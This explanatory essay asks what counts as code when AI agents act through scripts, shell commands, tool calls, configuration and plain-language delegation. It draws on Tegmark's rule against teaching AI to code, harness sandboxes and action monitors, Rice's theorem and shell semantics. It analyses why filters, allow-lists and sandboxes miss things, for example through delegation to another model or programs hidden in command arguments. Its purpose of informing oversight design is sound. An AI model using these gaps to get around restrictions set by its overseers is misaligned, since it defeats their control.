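# Where code ends: shell commands, tool calls and plain-language instructions as executable output

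## What does an AI agent put out, and why would anyone ban code?

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. The model produces text, ordinary software carries out the instructions in that text and returns the results, and the model then produces more text. Much of what agents produce is computer code, and some people who worry about advanced AI think nobody should have taught these systems to write it. A ban on code would need a way to tell code from everything else. This is seldom a practical problem with human programmers, but it is with agents, because an agent can often do the same job with a program, a one-line command, a filled-in form or a request in plain English.

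### One task, seven outputs

Take a small office chore: every night, move reports older than 30 days into an archive folder. An agent with this job could write a script in Python, a general-purpose programming language:

```python
import shutil, time
from pathlib import Path

cutoff = time.time() - 30 * 24 * 60 * 60
for report in Path("reports").glob("*.pdf"):
    if report.stat().st_mtime < cutoff:
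        shutil.move(report, "archive")
```

The Python runtime, the software that executes Python programs, works out the moment 30 days ago, goes through the PDF files one by one, and moves each file whose last change came before that moment. The agent could get the same effect with a shell command, a line of text that a command interpreter such as bash carries out:

```
find reports -maxdepth 1 -name '*.pdf' -mtime +29 -exec mv {} archive/ \;
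```

(The 29 is deliberate because `find` drops fractions of a day when it computes a file's age, so "more than 29" means 30 full days or more.) Neither text covers "every night". For that, the agent or its user has to add an entry to the table of a scheduler, a program that starts other programs at set times.

Many agents work through tool calls instead. A tool call is a structured message, usually in a notation named JSON, that names a function and supplies its arguments:

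```json
{"name": "list_files", "arguments": {"folder": "reports", "older_than_days": 30}}
{"name": "move_file", "arguments": {"file": "reports/sales-march.pdf", "to": "archive/"}}
{"name": "move_file", "arguments": {"file": "reports/sales-april.pdf", "to": "archive/"}}
```

The script moves the files with one line inside a loop. The tool calls contain no loop, so the model has to wait for the result of the first call and then write a separate `move_file` call for every old report.

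If the reports sit with a storage service, the agent can leave a rule in the service's settings and never come back to the job:

```yaml
name: archive-old-reports
source: reports/
older_than_days: 30
move_to: archive/
```

Lifecycle rules generally have this shape, although the field names here are illustrative and commercial services more often move old files to a cheaper class of storage than to another folder. The rule is declarative, meaning it specifies a condition and an outcome but not the steps between them. The service works out those steps, typically once a day.

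Some agents operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. Their output is a series of mouse positions and keys:

```
click 212,148          Reports folder
click 640,96           sort by date
click 420,310          first old report
shift+click 420,655    last old report
ctrl+x
click 212,180          Archive folder
ctrl+v
```

Or the agent can delegate. It sends an instruction to another language model that has access to the files:

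> Every night, move any report older than 30 days from the reports folder to the archive folder.

And if the agent has an email account, it can send the instruction to a human clerk:

> To the records office: Every night, move any report older than 30 days from the reports folder to the archive folder.

By morning the old reports are in the archive, whichever way the agent went about it. Which of the seven are code?

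Nearly all programmers would call the script code, and hardly anyone would say the same of an email to a clerk. It is harder to explain why. If the shell command is code because a machine acts on it, then the storage rule should be code too, since a machine also acts on that. A test based on conditions and repetition would count the English sentence as code, because it contains both ("every night", "any report older than 30 days"), but would exclude the list of `move_file` calls, which contains neither. The two English instructions are the same sentence sent to different recipients, so a test based only on wording cannot separate them.

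This report uses *interpreter* broadly to mean anything that takes a text and carries it out, such as a language runtime, a shell, a storage service, a language model or a person following orders. *Executable output* is text from a model that some interpreter will act on without anyone rewriting it first. All seven forms are executable output. Whether all seven are also code depends on what makes a text a program, a question that computer scientists, lawyers and engineers have answered differently.

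### The agent loop

These texts take effect only when the software around the model, called the *harness*, processes them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness works in Codex CLI, an OpenAI agent that writes and edits software on the user's own machine.

The harness first assembles a prompt, the text the model will respond to. In Codex the prompt contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, the folders the agent may write to, when it must ask for permission, the current folder, the user's shell, and then the user's request. Software on the model's side converts this text into *tokens*, whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one after another, and the software converts them back into text. The model itself only produces tokens and does not open files or contact other machines.

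Next the harness parses the text, or works out its structure. If the text is a message to the user, the turn is over. If it contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. Codex sends the conversation history again with every request. The cycle continues until the model produces a message with no further tool calls, and Bolin notes that a single turn could include hundreds of calls. The final message is often the agent's least important output. A software agent's main output is frequently the code it wrote or changed along the way.

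In one of Bolin's examples, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model outputs a tool call, which is a JSON message that names the tool `shell` and contains the command `cat README.md` as a string in its arguments. The harness interprets the JSON, and the shell interprets the command, which prints the file. The harness then adds the file's contents to the prompt under the same identification number as the call. The command could also start Python and pass it an entire script. One output can therefore be a tool call, a shell command and a Python program at the same time, so anyone who wanted to allow tool calls but forbid code would have to inspect the arguments.

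The same format also carries a very different kind of text. A call to Codex's `update_plan` tool looks just like a call that deletes a folder, but its arguments are a plan and an explanation, and it changes the agent's to-do list.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions such as running code, calling external APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another's services) and sending messages to other agents. Running code is only one of these three actions, and an agent can do the archive task through any of them.

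### Where the idea of withholding code came from

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, discussed the danger of teaching AI to code in an April 2023 podcast interview, Fridman's *The Case for Halting AI Development* (2023), excerpted in the clip *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*. He says that many safety researchers had for years counted teaching an AI to write code among the most dangerous things anyone could do with it, because code is the first step towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. He adds, ruefully, that people had already taught AI to write code.

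The rule appeared in writing twelve days later. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) listed things not to do with powerful AI and described the list as conventional past wisdom. The first item is "Don't teach it to code: this facilitates recursive self-improvement". The others are not to connect the system to the internet, not to give it a public API, and not to start an arms race. Tegmark wrote that the industry had broken all of these rules.

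Tegmark doesn't say how old the rule on code is or who first proposed it. In the interview, he credits the warning about the internet to Eliezer Yudkowsky and a warning against teaching AI about human psychology to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but he attributes the rule on code only to "safety researchers". The essay does trace the argument behind the rule to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

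Good's argument is about design and doesn't mention programming. Applying it to code is a natural inference, because an AI system is largely software and much of the work of building one is writing and testing programs. Tegmark notes that people have always used this year's technology to build next year's, so self-improvement in a loose sense isn't new. But as fewer and fewer humans take part, a cycle of improvement that takes years at the pace of human research might take weeks or hours. The final limit would be the laws of physics, which in Tegmark's account allow vastly more computation than anyone does today.

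The strongest argument for withholding code is that it would keep a person involved in AI self-improvement. A system that cannot program might still have excellent ideas about how to build its successor and could describe them in English, but a person would have to read them, judge them and turn them into software. Progress would then stay slow enough for people to notice if something was going wrong. The rule would also take effect well before anyone had a self-improving system to contain. The argument's weakness is its assumption that the reader is a person. If another model reads the ideas and can program, progress is no longer held to a human pace, even if the first model never writes any code.

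Sceptics in 2023 objected instead that large language models were unlikely to improve themselves quickly. Tegmark replied that Good's argument does not require the design to stay the same, since a language model might help to find a very different and much more efficient one. He argued that such designs must exist, because Einstein's brain did better physics than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with far less data and 12 watts of power. This answers the objection about architecture but does not show that code alone is enough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* takes the prospect of recursive self-improvement seriously, but says that it depends on having enough computing power and is not inevitable.

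Tegmark did not ask for a law against code generation either. Companies had already broken the rule by the time of his essay, in which he instead faulted their leaders for refusing a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4.

Practice has since gone the other way. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, by August Claude also led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it could do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised.

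### Text, ability, action, use

"AI systems must not write code" could be read as a ban on a kind of text, an ability, an action or a use. The outcome for the archive task is different under each reading.

An *output ban* forbids a system from producing a certain kind of text, whatever the text is for. To enforce it, a person or a filter has to inspect the model's output before an interpreter runs it. A ban on "programs in a programming language" would block a Python script and probably a shell command, but it would allow a plain-language instruction to another model, which may well respond by writing the script. An output ban is only as good as its description of the forbidden text, and people disagree about whether anyone can write a workable description for an agent.

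Tegmark's rule, "Don't teach it to code", restricts what a model is able to do. It applies to training, before there is any output to inspect, and a developer could check compliance by giving the model programming problems and seeing whether it fails. An advantage over a filter is that nobody can talk such a model into writing a script. However, the model also can't write harmless scripts, such as the archive script, and it can still give orders in English.

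Limits on action apply when something runs. Codex has a *sandbox*, a set of restrictions on which folders a process may change and whether it may use the network. If the archive folder is off limits, both the shell command and the Python script fail, and nobody has to decide whether either is code. Tegmark's advice against connecting AI to the internet is also a limit on action. But such limits hold only where someone has installed them. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox covers only the agent's own shell tool; tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits, and no sandbox covers the clerk. At Anthropic, a monitor screens every action by agents on the company's most-used internal platform before it runs. Raj reports that in August 2026 the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

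A ban on a use forbids a purpose without restricting the text, the ability or most actions. Tegmark's rule against a public API comes close to this, since it aimed to keep malicious people from building the system into their own programs. A newer example addresses the original worry directly. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days between training one model and using it to train the next, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed 60 to 90 days for frontier models. During the wait, the new model could still write archive scripts without breaking the rule. Michael Sellitto, who heads the company's policy work in the Asia-Pacific region, said that such a limit would need a means of verification. A script that trains a model can look the same whether the result will be a student's exercise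 or the company's next system, so an inspector who reads the code still has to find out what it is for.

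## What makes a text a program?

Before an inspector can ask what a piece of code is for, someone must decide which texts are code. At least four tests are possible. A text passes a test of *form* if it is written in a programming language. It passes a test of *power* if its language is *Turing-complete*, meaning that with enough time and memory it can express any computation that any computer can do. It passes a test of *purpose* if someone wrote it to instruct a machine, and a test of *execution* if an interpreter will act on it.

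The Python archive script passes all four, so we can't use it to choose between them. Other kinds of text are more useful for this: HTML (the notation for web pages), SQL (the language for querying and changing databases), regular expressions (patterns that search tools use to find text), spreadsheet formulas, and sheet music.

### Four tests and five hard cases

These are the results if each text goes where such texts usually go:

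| | Form | Power | Purpose | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML page | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes, by a browser |
| SQL query | Usually yes | Since 1999 | Yes | Yes, by a database |
| Regular expression | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes, by a search tool |
| Spreadsheet formula | Disputed | In Excel, since 2020 | Yes | Yes, by a spreadsheet |
| Sheet music | No | No | No, it is for musicians | Yes, by a musician |

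The easiest way to test whether a text is a program is by its form. Python's parser can check in milliseconds whether a text is valid Python, and nobody has to guess at anyone's intentions. But the parser accepts the text `42`, a complete Python program that does nothing visible, and rejects a 500-line script with one missing bracket, which any programmer would still call code. In *What is Software?* (1988), the philosopher Peter Suber warns against defining bad software as non-software, which he compares to the old confusion in legal theory between bad law and no law at all. The test also needs a list of programming languages, and people disagree about whether to include languages like HTML, officially a markup language, and SQL, a query language. An HTML page can also contain an entire JavaScript program, much as a tool call can contain a shell command.

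One could try to settle the list mathematically, by testing computational power. Rapaport's *Philosophy of Computer Science* (2023) gives the usual requirement, which is that a programming language needs the basic operations of a Turing machine and three ways of combining them: doing one step after another, choosing between steps, and repeating steps while some condition holds. HTML fails because it lacks some of these. Regular expressions, in the strict textbook sense, also fail because each one describes a machine with a fixed number of states, which can't check whether brackets balance if they may nest to any depth. Sheet music has repeat signs and alternative endings, which give it more control flow than HTML, but a score can't compute anything with them.

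SQL and spreadsheets show why Turing-completeness is an odd test of whether a text is code. Queries in early standard SQL always finished. The 1999 standard added recursive queries, which are enough to simulate a Turing machine. Excel's formulas followed in December 2020, when Microsoft announced LAMBDA, which lets users define functions that call themselves. If Turing-completeness makes a text code, then `=SUM(A1:A10)` became code around that time in millions of existing workbooks, without anyone editing them. Turing-completeness is also a property of a language, and a single text may use very little of what its language can do. The archive script, for example, is in Python, but its only loop ends when the files run out.

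Defining a program by its purpose, as text written for a machine to execute, comes closer to ordinary usage. This definition includes spreadsheet formulas and database queries but excludes musical scores, which composers write for people. However, interpreters process text regardless of what the writer intended. For years, Excel converted the gene name MARCH1 to the first of March, even though biologists had typed it as a name. In 2020, the committee that names human genes renamed the gene MARCHF1 to avoid the problem.

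Philosophers also disagree about purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, Suber holds that without goals nobody could assess whether a program is correct. Rapaport replies that a purpose may help a person understand a program but that the machine doesn't need one, since a computer can add numbers without understanding that it is adding. Both can be right, because assessing a program is different from running it. For a ban, the practical difficulty is finding evidence of purpose. The best clue is usually where the agent's output is sent. A string in the shell tool's argument, for example, is there for the shell. An inspector who relies on this clue is now applying the execution test.

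If a text is a program when something executes it, every row of the table qualifies, including the score. (Suber asks whether the score of Bach's *Art of the Fugue*, together with a human interpreter, is the software of an organ.) But under this test a text can stop being code without changing. The archive script is code in a terminal but not in a blog post, unless a reader copies it out and runs it. Suber avoids this by counting whatever *could* run, so that a word processor is still software while it sits in a drawer, but that definition has to specify which machine the text could run on.

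### Program and data on one tape

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a paper tape divided into squares, reading one square at a time. A fixed table of rules determines, from the machine's current state and the symbol it reads, which symbol it writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. One table makes the machine add numbers, and another makes it sort them. Because a table is finite, anyone can write it on a tape as a string of symbols. Turing designed a *universal machine* whose table makes it read such a description, find the rule that applies, carry it out on another part of the tape, and repeat. With the right description on its tape, the universal machine can do the work of any other such machine.

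Rapaport compares an ordinary Turing machine to a music box with a single tune, and the universal machine to a player piano, which plays whatever is on the roll. Stored-program computers, which engineers began building in the late 1940s, follow the same plan, with one memory for both the instructions and the numbers they work on. The contents of a memory cell don't show whether they are an instruction or a number. Rapaport points out that the universal machine can even overwrite its own program, because the program is on the tape the machine writes on. None of this applies to a program wired into the machine, but hardly any software today is of that kind.

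A result called the S-m-n theorem shows how freely material can move across the line. For any program that takes two inputs, *y* and *z*, there is another program that has *y* built in, takes only *z*, and gives the same results. In symbols:

φₓ(*y*, *z*) = φₛ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎(*z*)

Here φₓ is program number *x* in some numbered list of all programs, and *s* is a mechanical procedure that computes the new program's number from *x* and *y*. The archive script has the number 30 built in. A version that read the 30 from a settings file would move the same reports, but the 30 would be data. The whole script can also be data. The Python runtime is a program with two inputs, a script and whatever the script works on, so the program the processor runs is the runtime, and the archive script is a file that the runtime reads.

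A string is a program only relative to an interpreter. For example, the shell bash splits the string `find reports` at the space, treats the first word as the name of a program, searches a list of folders for that program, and starts it with the second word as its argument. The `find` program then prints the path of everything in the folder `reports` and its subfolders. If the current folder contains nothing called `reports`, it prints an error.

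The twelve characters alone don't show what will happen when someone or something receives them. An office clerk who gets the same two words by email will look for some reports, may ask which ones, and will probably find them even if someone has renamed the folder. The Windows command prompt has an unrelated program called `find`, which searches for text inside files and rejects the line because the search text isn't in quotation marks. Python rejects the line as a syntax error.

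### How philosophers define a program

James Moor's "Three Myths of Computer Science" (1978), an early attempt at a definition, defines a program as a set of instructions that a computer may execute, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People can study a program as symbols or as a physical pattern, and it always has some physical form, even if only on paper. One of Moor's three myths is that software and hardware are different kinds of thing. The earliest programs were patterns of physical levers, and an engineer who designs circuits may call something software that a developer calls hardware. On this view, the distinction is useful for dividing up work but has no deeper basis.

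Moor's definition rules out the email to the clerk, since a clerk is not a computer. It is less clear whether the storage rule counts as a set of instructions, because it is declarative and lists no steps. The philosopher Paul Thagard held that programs are procedural rather than declarative. Rapaport objects that people can often translate procedural programs into declarative ones, and that a program in the language Prolog can be read either way. If Rapaport is right, an inspector can't exclude the storage rule merely because it lists no steps.

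Suber goes much further and argues that every pattern is software, including the trees in the Yukon and a dirty ashtray. Given any finite string of bits, a clever enough person could invent a language in which the string is a program that does something interesting, and then a machine to run it. Suber calls this the Noiseless Principle, because no pattern is noise to every possible machine. The logic is hard to fault, but whoever builds a machine that runs ashtrays has put all of the interesting behaviour into the machine.

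The philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion about computers, that anything could count as one if an observer chose to describe it so. Patrick Hayes, an AI researcher, objected that the word would then mean nothing, since everything would be a computer. Hayes compared a computer to "magic paper", on which the writing can change itself because some of it acts as instructions that alter the rest. An ashtray does not do this, so it is not a computer. A rule-maker can avoid Suber's conclusion in a similar way, by counting only interpreters that exist and that the text can reach. Suber says that anyone may withhold the name "software" from patterns whose machine nobody has built, provided they admit that someone could build it. What counts as software then depends on which machines exist, and this changes over time. In 1988, for example, Suber could still write that no machine was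 able to use English as software.

Other definitions take form into account. William Duncan defines software as a set of instructions in some programming language that act as specifications for a device able to read them. Timothy Colburn calls software a "concrete abstraction". Nurbay Irmak finds that contradictory and prefers "abstract artifact", something that people create and can lose but that has no location. Their disagreement doesn't affect which texts a filter should stop, but Duncan's definition usefully implies that a machine is malfunctioning if it does something other than what the program specifies. Raymond Turner similarly requires a programming language to have a semantics, an account of what each construct means, that determines whether an implementation is correct. By that standard, a Python runtime would be wrong if it moved 20-day-old reports while running the archive script,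 but a clerk could defend counting the 30 days from the date printed on the report rather than from the last change to the file.

William Rapaport's definition of an algorithm also depends on who carries it out. Every step must be unambiguous *for the executor*, which must know how to do it and what to do next. A sentence could therefore be an algorithm for an experienced clerk but not for a new one. The Encyclopedia also describes a series of levels: intention, specification, algorithm, source code, machine code and the running machine. "Move any report older than 30 days" would normally be a specification, and the script would be one way of implementing it. But each level acts as a specification for the one below, as source code does for machine code, so a text can be both a specification and a program. The sentence about old reports would be a program too if something could translate it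 through the remaining levels without a programmer's help.

### When input acts as a program

Security researchers came to the same subject because attackers kept gaining control of computers by sending them what everyone had thought was data. In *The Science of Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2011) blamed a huge share of insecurity on message formats that software cannot process securely without solving provably unsolvable problems. Their approach is called *language-theoretic security*. Any program that accepts input has a part that parses it, even if nobody designed that part as a parser. The input determines which steps the parser takes, so a complicated enough input is in effect a program and the parser is its interpreter.

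According to Wikipedia, a central hypothesis of the field is that vulnerabilities increase with the computational power of the parser. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) draws practical conclusions for checking input and designing software, using security flaws in common protocols as examples. The hypothesis describes a tendency, so even a very simple parser may contain a disastrous bug.

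Thomas Dullien, a security researcher, formalized part of this picture in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). Dullien starts from the machine the developer intends, which has a definite set of states and moves between them. The program imitates this machine on a general-purpose computer, which has far more states than the design needs. Some of the computer's states correspond to states of the intended machine, and others occur briefly during moves between those states. Dullien calls the rest *weird states* because they have no meaning in the design.

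If a bug or a hardware fault puts the computer into a weird state, the program keeps applying its usual operations, and each new input selects another one. The result is a *weird machine*, a computer that nobody designed and that takes its instructions from the input. An exploit is a program for this machine that breaks one of the system's security rules. In Dullien's words, "Sending input is the same thing as programming." This holds even when nothing has gone wrong, although a healthy program lets an outsider do very little. The owner regards the software as the program and the input as data, while an outsider who controls only the input can regard them the other way round, and the mathematics is the same.

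How much a message can make the receiving software do depends on details that no sender can see. Dullien wrote two versions of a tiny server that stores secrets under passwords, one using a plain array and the other using linked lists for speed. Dullien proved that an attacker able to flip one chosen bit of memory, outside the processor's registers, gains no meaningful advantage against the array version but can steal a secret from the linked-list version. Both versions accept the same messages, so an inspector who saw only the messages could not tell which of them amounted to a successful program.

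Turing-completeness can also arise by accident. C++ templates exist so that a programmer can write a function once and use it for many types of data. In 1994 Erwin Unruh showed the C++ committee a short program that would not compile, but whose error messages contained prime numbers that the compiler had calculated while processing the templates. It later became clear that templates can express any computation, so a C++ compiler also runs programs in a second language made up of templates.

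The other example is the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, whose rules Alex Churchill, Stella Biderman and Austin Herrick showed in 2019 to be Turing-complete. They found an arrangement of real cards that forces every subsequent move. These moves carry out the steps of a Turing machine, with creatures on the table standing for the symbols on its tape, and one player wins if and only if the machine stops. Under a definition of code based on expressive power, that arrangement of cards would count as a program, but an ordinary HTML page would not.

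### What a filter can know about behaviour

An inspector might give up on defining code and instead sort texts by what they do, for example by blocking every program that would delete a file. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program in a Turing-complete language. His result, *Rice's theorem*, applies to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. Rice stated it for the results that programs compute, but the same argument works for effects such as deleting files.

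The proof relies on an earlier result of Turing's, that no procedure can decide for every program and input whether the program will ever stop. (If one could, somebody could write a program that applied the procedure to itself and then did the opposite of the prediction.) Now suppose that a perfect filter for file deletion exists. Take any program *P* and any input *x*, and write a new program *Q* with two steps:

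1. Run *P* on *x* in a sealed simulation, where it cannot touch any real files.
2. When *P* stops, delete a file.

If *P* stops, *Q* deletes a file. If *P* runs forever, *Q* never reaches its second step and deletes nothing. The filter's verdict on *Q* would therefore reveal whether *P* stops on *x*. Since *P* and *x* could be anything, the filter would do what Turing showed to be impossible, and so it cannot exist. For another property, replace step 2 with the behaviour of some program that has it. (If a program that runs forever and does nothing already has the property, apply the argument to the opposite property.)

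The theorem rules out only a filter that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. A real filter can give up any one of these. It can block every program it can't clear, as compilers do when they reject a program whose types don't match, though this also stops some harmless programs. It can accept only programs written in a language too weak for the theorem to apply. Or it can check a narrower property, such as whether the program deletes a file within its first million steps on one particular input, by running the program in a sandbox. Many individual programs are also easy to judge, and anyone who reads Python can see what the archive script does.

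Rice's theorem does not apply to questions of form, such as whether a text is valid Python or contains the word `delete`, which are decidable. The theorem is therefore an objection to an output ban that promises to catch every text with a forbidden effect and nothing else, but not to one that lists forbidden languages.

Strictly speaking, the theorem applies only to machines with unlimited memory, and every real computer has a finite amount. Dullien therefore models all real software as machines with finitely many states. A filter could in principle check every state, but in practice there are too many. Even Dullien's toy computer, with 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each, has 2 to the power of 2,097,152 possible memory contents.

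Filters also face a simpler problem, unrelated to Rice's theorem. A one-line script that downloads and runs a file will do whatever that file contains when it is downloaded, which no analysis of the line can determine in advance.

### Power and harm

Computational power is a poor guide to danger. On a Linux computer, an administrator can type:

```
mkfs.ext4 /dev/sdb
```

Running `mkfs` on a disk creates a new, empty file system and, for ordinary purposes, erases whatever the disk held before. The command line contains no loops, conditions or arithmetic, because those are all in the `mkfs` program, which was already on the computer. The SQL statement `DELETE FROM reports;` is just as simple. It deletes every record in a table, and did so long before SQL had recursive queries.

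At the other extreme is the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle by John Conway in which squares on a grid turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The puzzle is Turing-complete, so a starting pattern could be a program for any calculation, and enthusiasts have built working computers inside it. The worst likely result of running a pattern is some wasted time and electricity. A filter could catch the `mkfs` line by looking for one word, whereas by Rice's theorem no filter could predict the behaviour of every Game of Life pattern. Nobody needs such a filter, though, since a pattern can only switch squares on and off.

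The two differ in what their interpreters can access, a disk in one case and a grid of squares in the other. Dullien similarly defines an exploit by whether a program for the weird machine breaks a security rule, whereas security researchers had often shown that a flaw was serious by showing that it gave an attacker Turing-complete computation. An attacker who can read one stored password doesn't need a universal computer. The fear behind Tegmark's rule doesn't depend on universal computation either, since someone with access to a laboratory's training system might start training a new model with a single command that contains no loop.

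## Are shell commands and configuration files code?

A shell command with no loop is still written in a language that has loops. The shell that runs `mkfs` also runs programs of any length, without being told in advance which it will receive. Most configuration files are just lists of settings, but some that look like lists of settings can start any program on the machine.

### How a shell reads a line

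POSIX, the standard that The Open Group (2024) publishes for Unix-like systems, sets out what a shell does with its input. Take a line that counts the PDF files in a folder and saves the answer:

```
ls reports/*.pdf | wc -l > "$HOME/count.txt"
```

The shell first splits the line into words and the operators `|` and `>`. It then parses the result and finds two simple commands, `ls` and `wc`. The `|` joins them into a *pipeline*, where the output of one command becomes the input of the next.

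The shell then performs *expansion*, replacing parts of the text with other text. `$HOME` becomes the path of the user's home folder, and `reports/*.pdf` becomes a list of all the matching files. If the folder holds three PDFs, `ls` receives three file names instead of the pattern. Quotation marks can prevent this, which is why the archive command in the first section had `'*.pdf'` in single quotes, so that the shell would pass the pattern itself to `find`. The `>` is a *redirection*. The shell opens `count.txt`, sends the output of `wc` there, and drops the operator and the file name from the command's arguments.

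The shell then looks for the programs to run, checking its own built-in commands and functions before the folders listed in `PATH`. When the programs finish, it records an *exit status*, a number that is zero if all went well. Later commands can depend on this number. In `a && b`, `b` runs only if `a` succeeded, and in `a || b`, it runs only if `a` failed.

A shell can compute parts of a command before running it. It does arithmetic inside `$((...))`, and it runs the commands inside `$(...)` and inserts their output. For example, `mv old.pdf "archive/$(date +%Y)/"` moves a file to a folder named after the current year. POSIX allows almost any valid shell program inside `$(...)`, so an argument to `mv` can contain a program.

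### From a command to a script

Here is the archive task again, growing a little with each line:

```
mv reports/sales-march.pdf archive/
mv reports/*.pdf archive/
find reports -maxdepth 1 -name '*.pdf' -mtime +29 | sort > old.txt
while IFS= read -r f; do mv "$f" archive/ && echo "$f" >> moved.txt; done < old.txt
```

The first `mv` line moves one report, and the second moves all of them. The `find` line is a pipeline that saves a sorted list of the old reports. The `while` line goes through that list, moves each file, and adds its name to a log if the move succeeded. Saving the `find` and `while` lines in a file named `archive.sh` makes them a script, which `sh archive.sh` runs.

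It is hard to say which shell commands a rule against code should forbid. Without pipes, an agent can still save one command's output in a file and pass the file to the next command. Without loops, it can still use an asterisk to move a hundred files at once, and `&&` works like an `if`. Counting lines doesn't work because a semicolon can replace a line break, and POSIX sets no maximum length for a command beyond what the machine can hold. Whether the text is in a file makes no difference either, since the shell accepts the same language from a file, a keyboard, or a string passed by another program.

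Agents usually take the last of these routes. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes an agent that can access a codebase only through a shell tool. According to the description given to the model, the tool runs each command through `/bin/sh -c`, so pipes, redirections and built-in commands all work. Permission to run commands therefore lets this agent write shell programs. The harness rejects some commands by default, including `rm -rf`, `sudo` and `git push`, and runs certain read-only ones, such as `ls` and `cat`, without asking the user. Both lists are based on the damage a command might do, not on whether it is code.

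Programmers have separated simple commands from the rest at least once, for speed rather than safety. Those working on Multics, an operating system of the 1960s, found their shell very slow in early tests. According to Multicians, a site about the system's history, they wrote a separate "mini-shell" for command lines that contained no special characters. A safety rule could use the same test, which a computer could apply without error, but it would allow `mkfs.ext4 /dev/sdb`, which erases a disk, and `sh archive.sh`, which runs an entire script, while blocking `mv reports/*.pdf archive/` because of the asterisk.

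Allowing only the commands on an approved list does not keep code out, because many everyday commands accept small programs as arguments. The text editor `sed` takes an editing script, and the text processor `awk` takes a program written in a full language with variables and loops. `find` takes a logical expression and can start another command for every match. Language runtimes such as Python's are commands too. A list of permitted names therefore lets code through unless someone also works out which arguments of each command can contain a program. This is easy for `ls`, but for a tool with a hundred options it takes an expert, and a new version of the tool may change the answer.

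### How command languages became programming languages

The designers of early command languages often did not intend to create a programming language. IBM's System/360 computers, announced in 1964, used Job Control Language (JCL) to specify which programs to run and on which files. In Shustek's *An Interview with Fred Brooks*, Brooks, who managed the development of the System/360 and its operating system, calls JCL the worst mistake the team made. They had thought of it as six little control cards to put in front of a program, so they never gave it proper branching or subroutines, but users programmed in it anyway. However, *NPLIHK*, a blog post about JCL, counts it among the things that people often call programming languages but that aren't.

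At MIT, about sixty years ago, Louis Pouzin was approaching the same idea deliberately. In *The Origin of the Shell* (2000), Pouzin recalls that after writing dozens of commands for a time-sharing system called CTSS, he came to think that commands should be building blocks for further commands. This led to RUNCOM, a program that ran a file of commands and filled in their arguments. It was an instant success because people could go home in the evening and leave it to rename and move whole directories of files overnight. Pouzin then proposed a similar command language for Multics and coined the word "shell" for it.

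The first Unix shell, by Ken Thompson, could make choices with `if` and jump to another part of a file with `goto`. *The Unix Command Language*, a commentary on Thompson's description, considers this barely enough to make the shell an interpreter for a programming language. Mashey's *Using a Command Language as a High-Level Programming Language* describes a 1976 version from Bell Laboratories in which `if` and `goto` were ordinary commands, separate from the shell. `goto` worked by changing the place in the file from which the shell would read its next line. A list of permitted commands on that system could therefore have included control flow without anyone adding a feature to the shell.

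Mashey also examined 1,725 stored shell procedures from a population of more than 500 users. Of these, 21% were a single line, 54% were longer but had no control logic, and 25% had loops or branches. The 75% without loops or branches fits the view that shell use is mostly giving orders, with a little programming, but about 80% of the commands run on the larger machines ran from inside stored procedures. In addition, 30% of the procedures mixed shell commands with input for other programs, such as instructions for a text editor.

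Users started compiled programs and shell procedures in the same way. Mashey considered this a virtue because a programmer could replace one with the other without users having to change their habits. GNU's *What is a shell?* describes the same arrangement today, in which a file of commands itself becomes a command with the same status as those that came with the system.

Shell commands are code under a test of form or of computational power. In *The UNIX Shell*, Bourne (1978) called the new shell a "command programming language" and gave it `while`, `if`, `for`, `case`, variables and parameters. Bash, the shell most agents use, descends from it. A short command is often easy to read and does one familiar thing, which is the argument for exempting shell commands, but the same is true of a short Python script.

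### From settings to programs

Configuration files have no comparable history of growing into one language. They come in hundreds of formats, and the software that reads them varies even more than the formats do:

| Text | What it contains | What its reader does |
|---|---|---|
| Colour setting | A name and a colour | Paints a window |
| Storage-lifecycle rule | An age and a destination | Moves or deletes files |
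| Scheduler entry | A time and a shell command | Runs the command at that time |
| Build file | Products, their ingredients and the commands that make them | Runs the commands for anything out of date |
| Continuous-integration workflow | Events, conditions and commands | Runs the commands on a server, for example when a programmer submits a change |
| Infrastructure description | Servers, networks and access rights | Creates, changes or removes them |

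Size is a bad guide to where a file belongs in this table. A colour theme can run to several hundred lines and still do nothing except paint, whereas the scheduler entry for the archive task needs only one:

```
0 2 * * * /home/office/archive.sh
```

The first five fields mean two o'clock every morning, and the rest is a shell command, which can run anything the owner's account is allowed to run. The other formats often allow shell commands too. A typical continuous-integration workflow is a file in YAML, a notation for structured data, with a shell script stored as a string in one field. The YAML parser treats the script as text, and the server then passes it to a shell.

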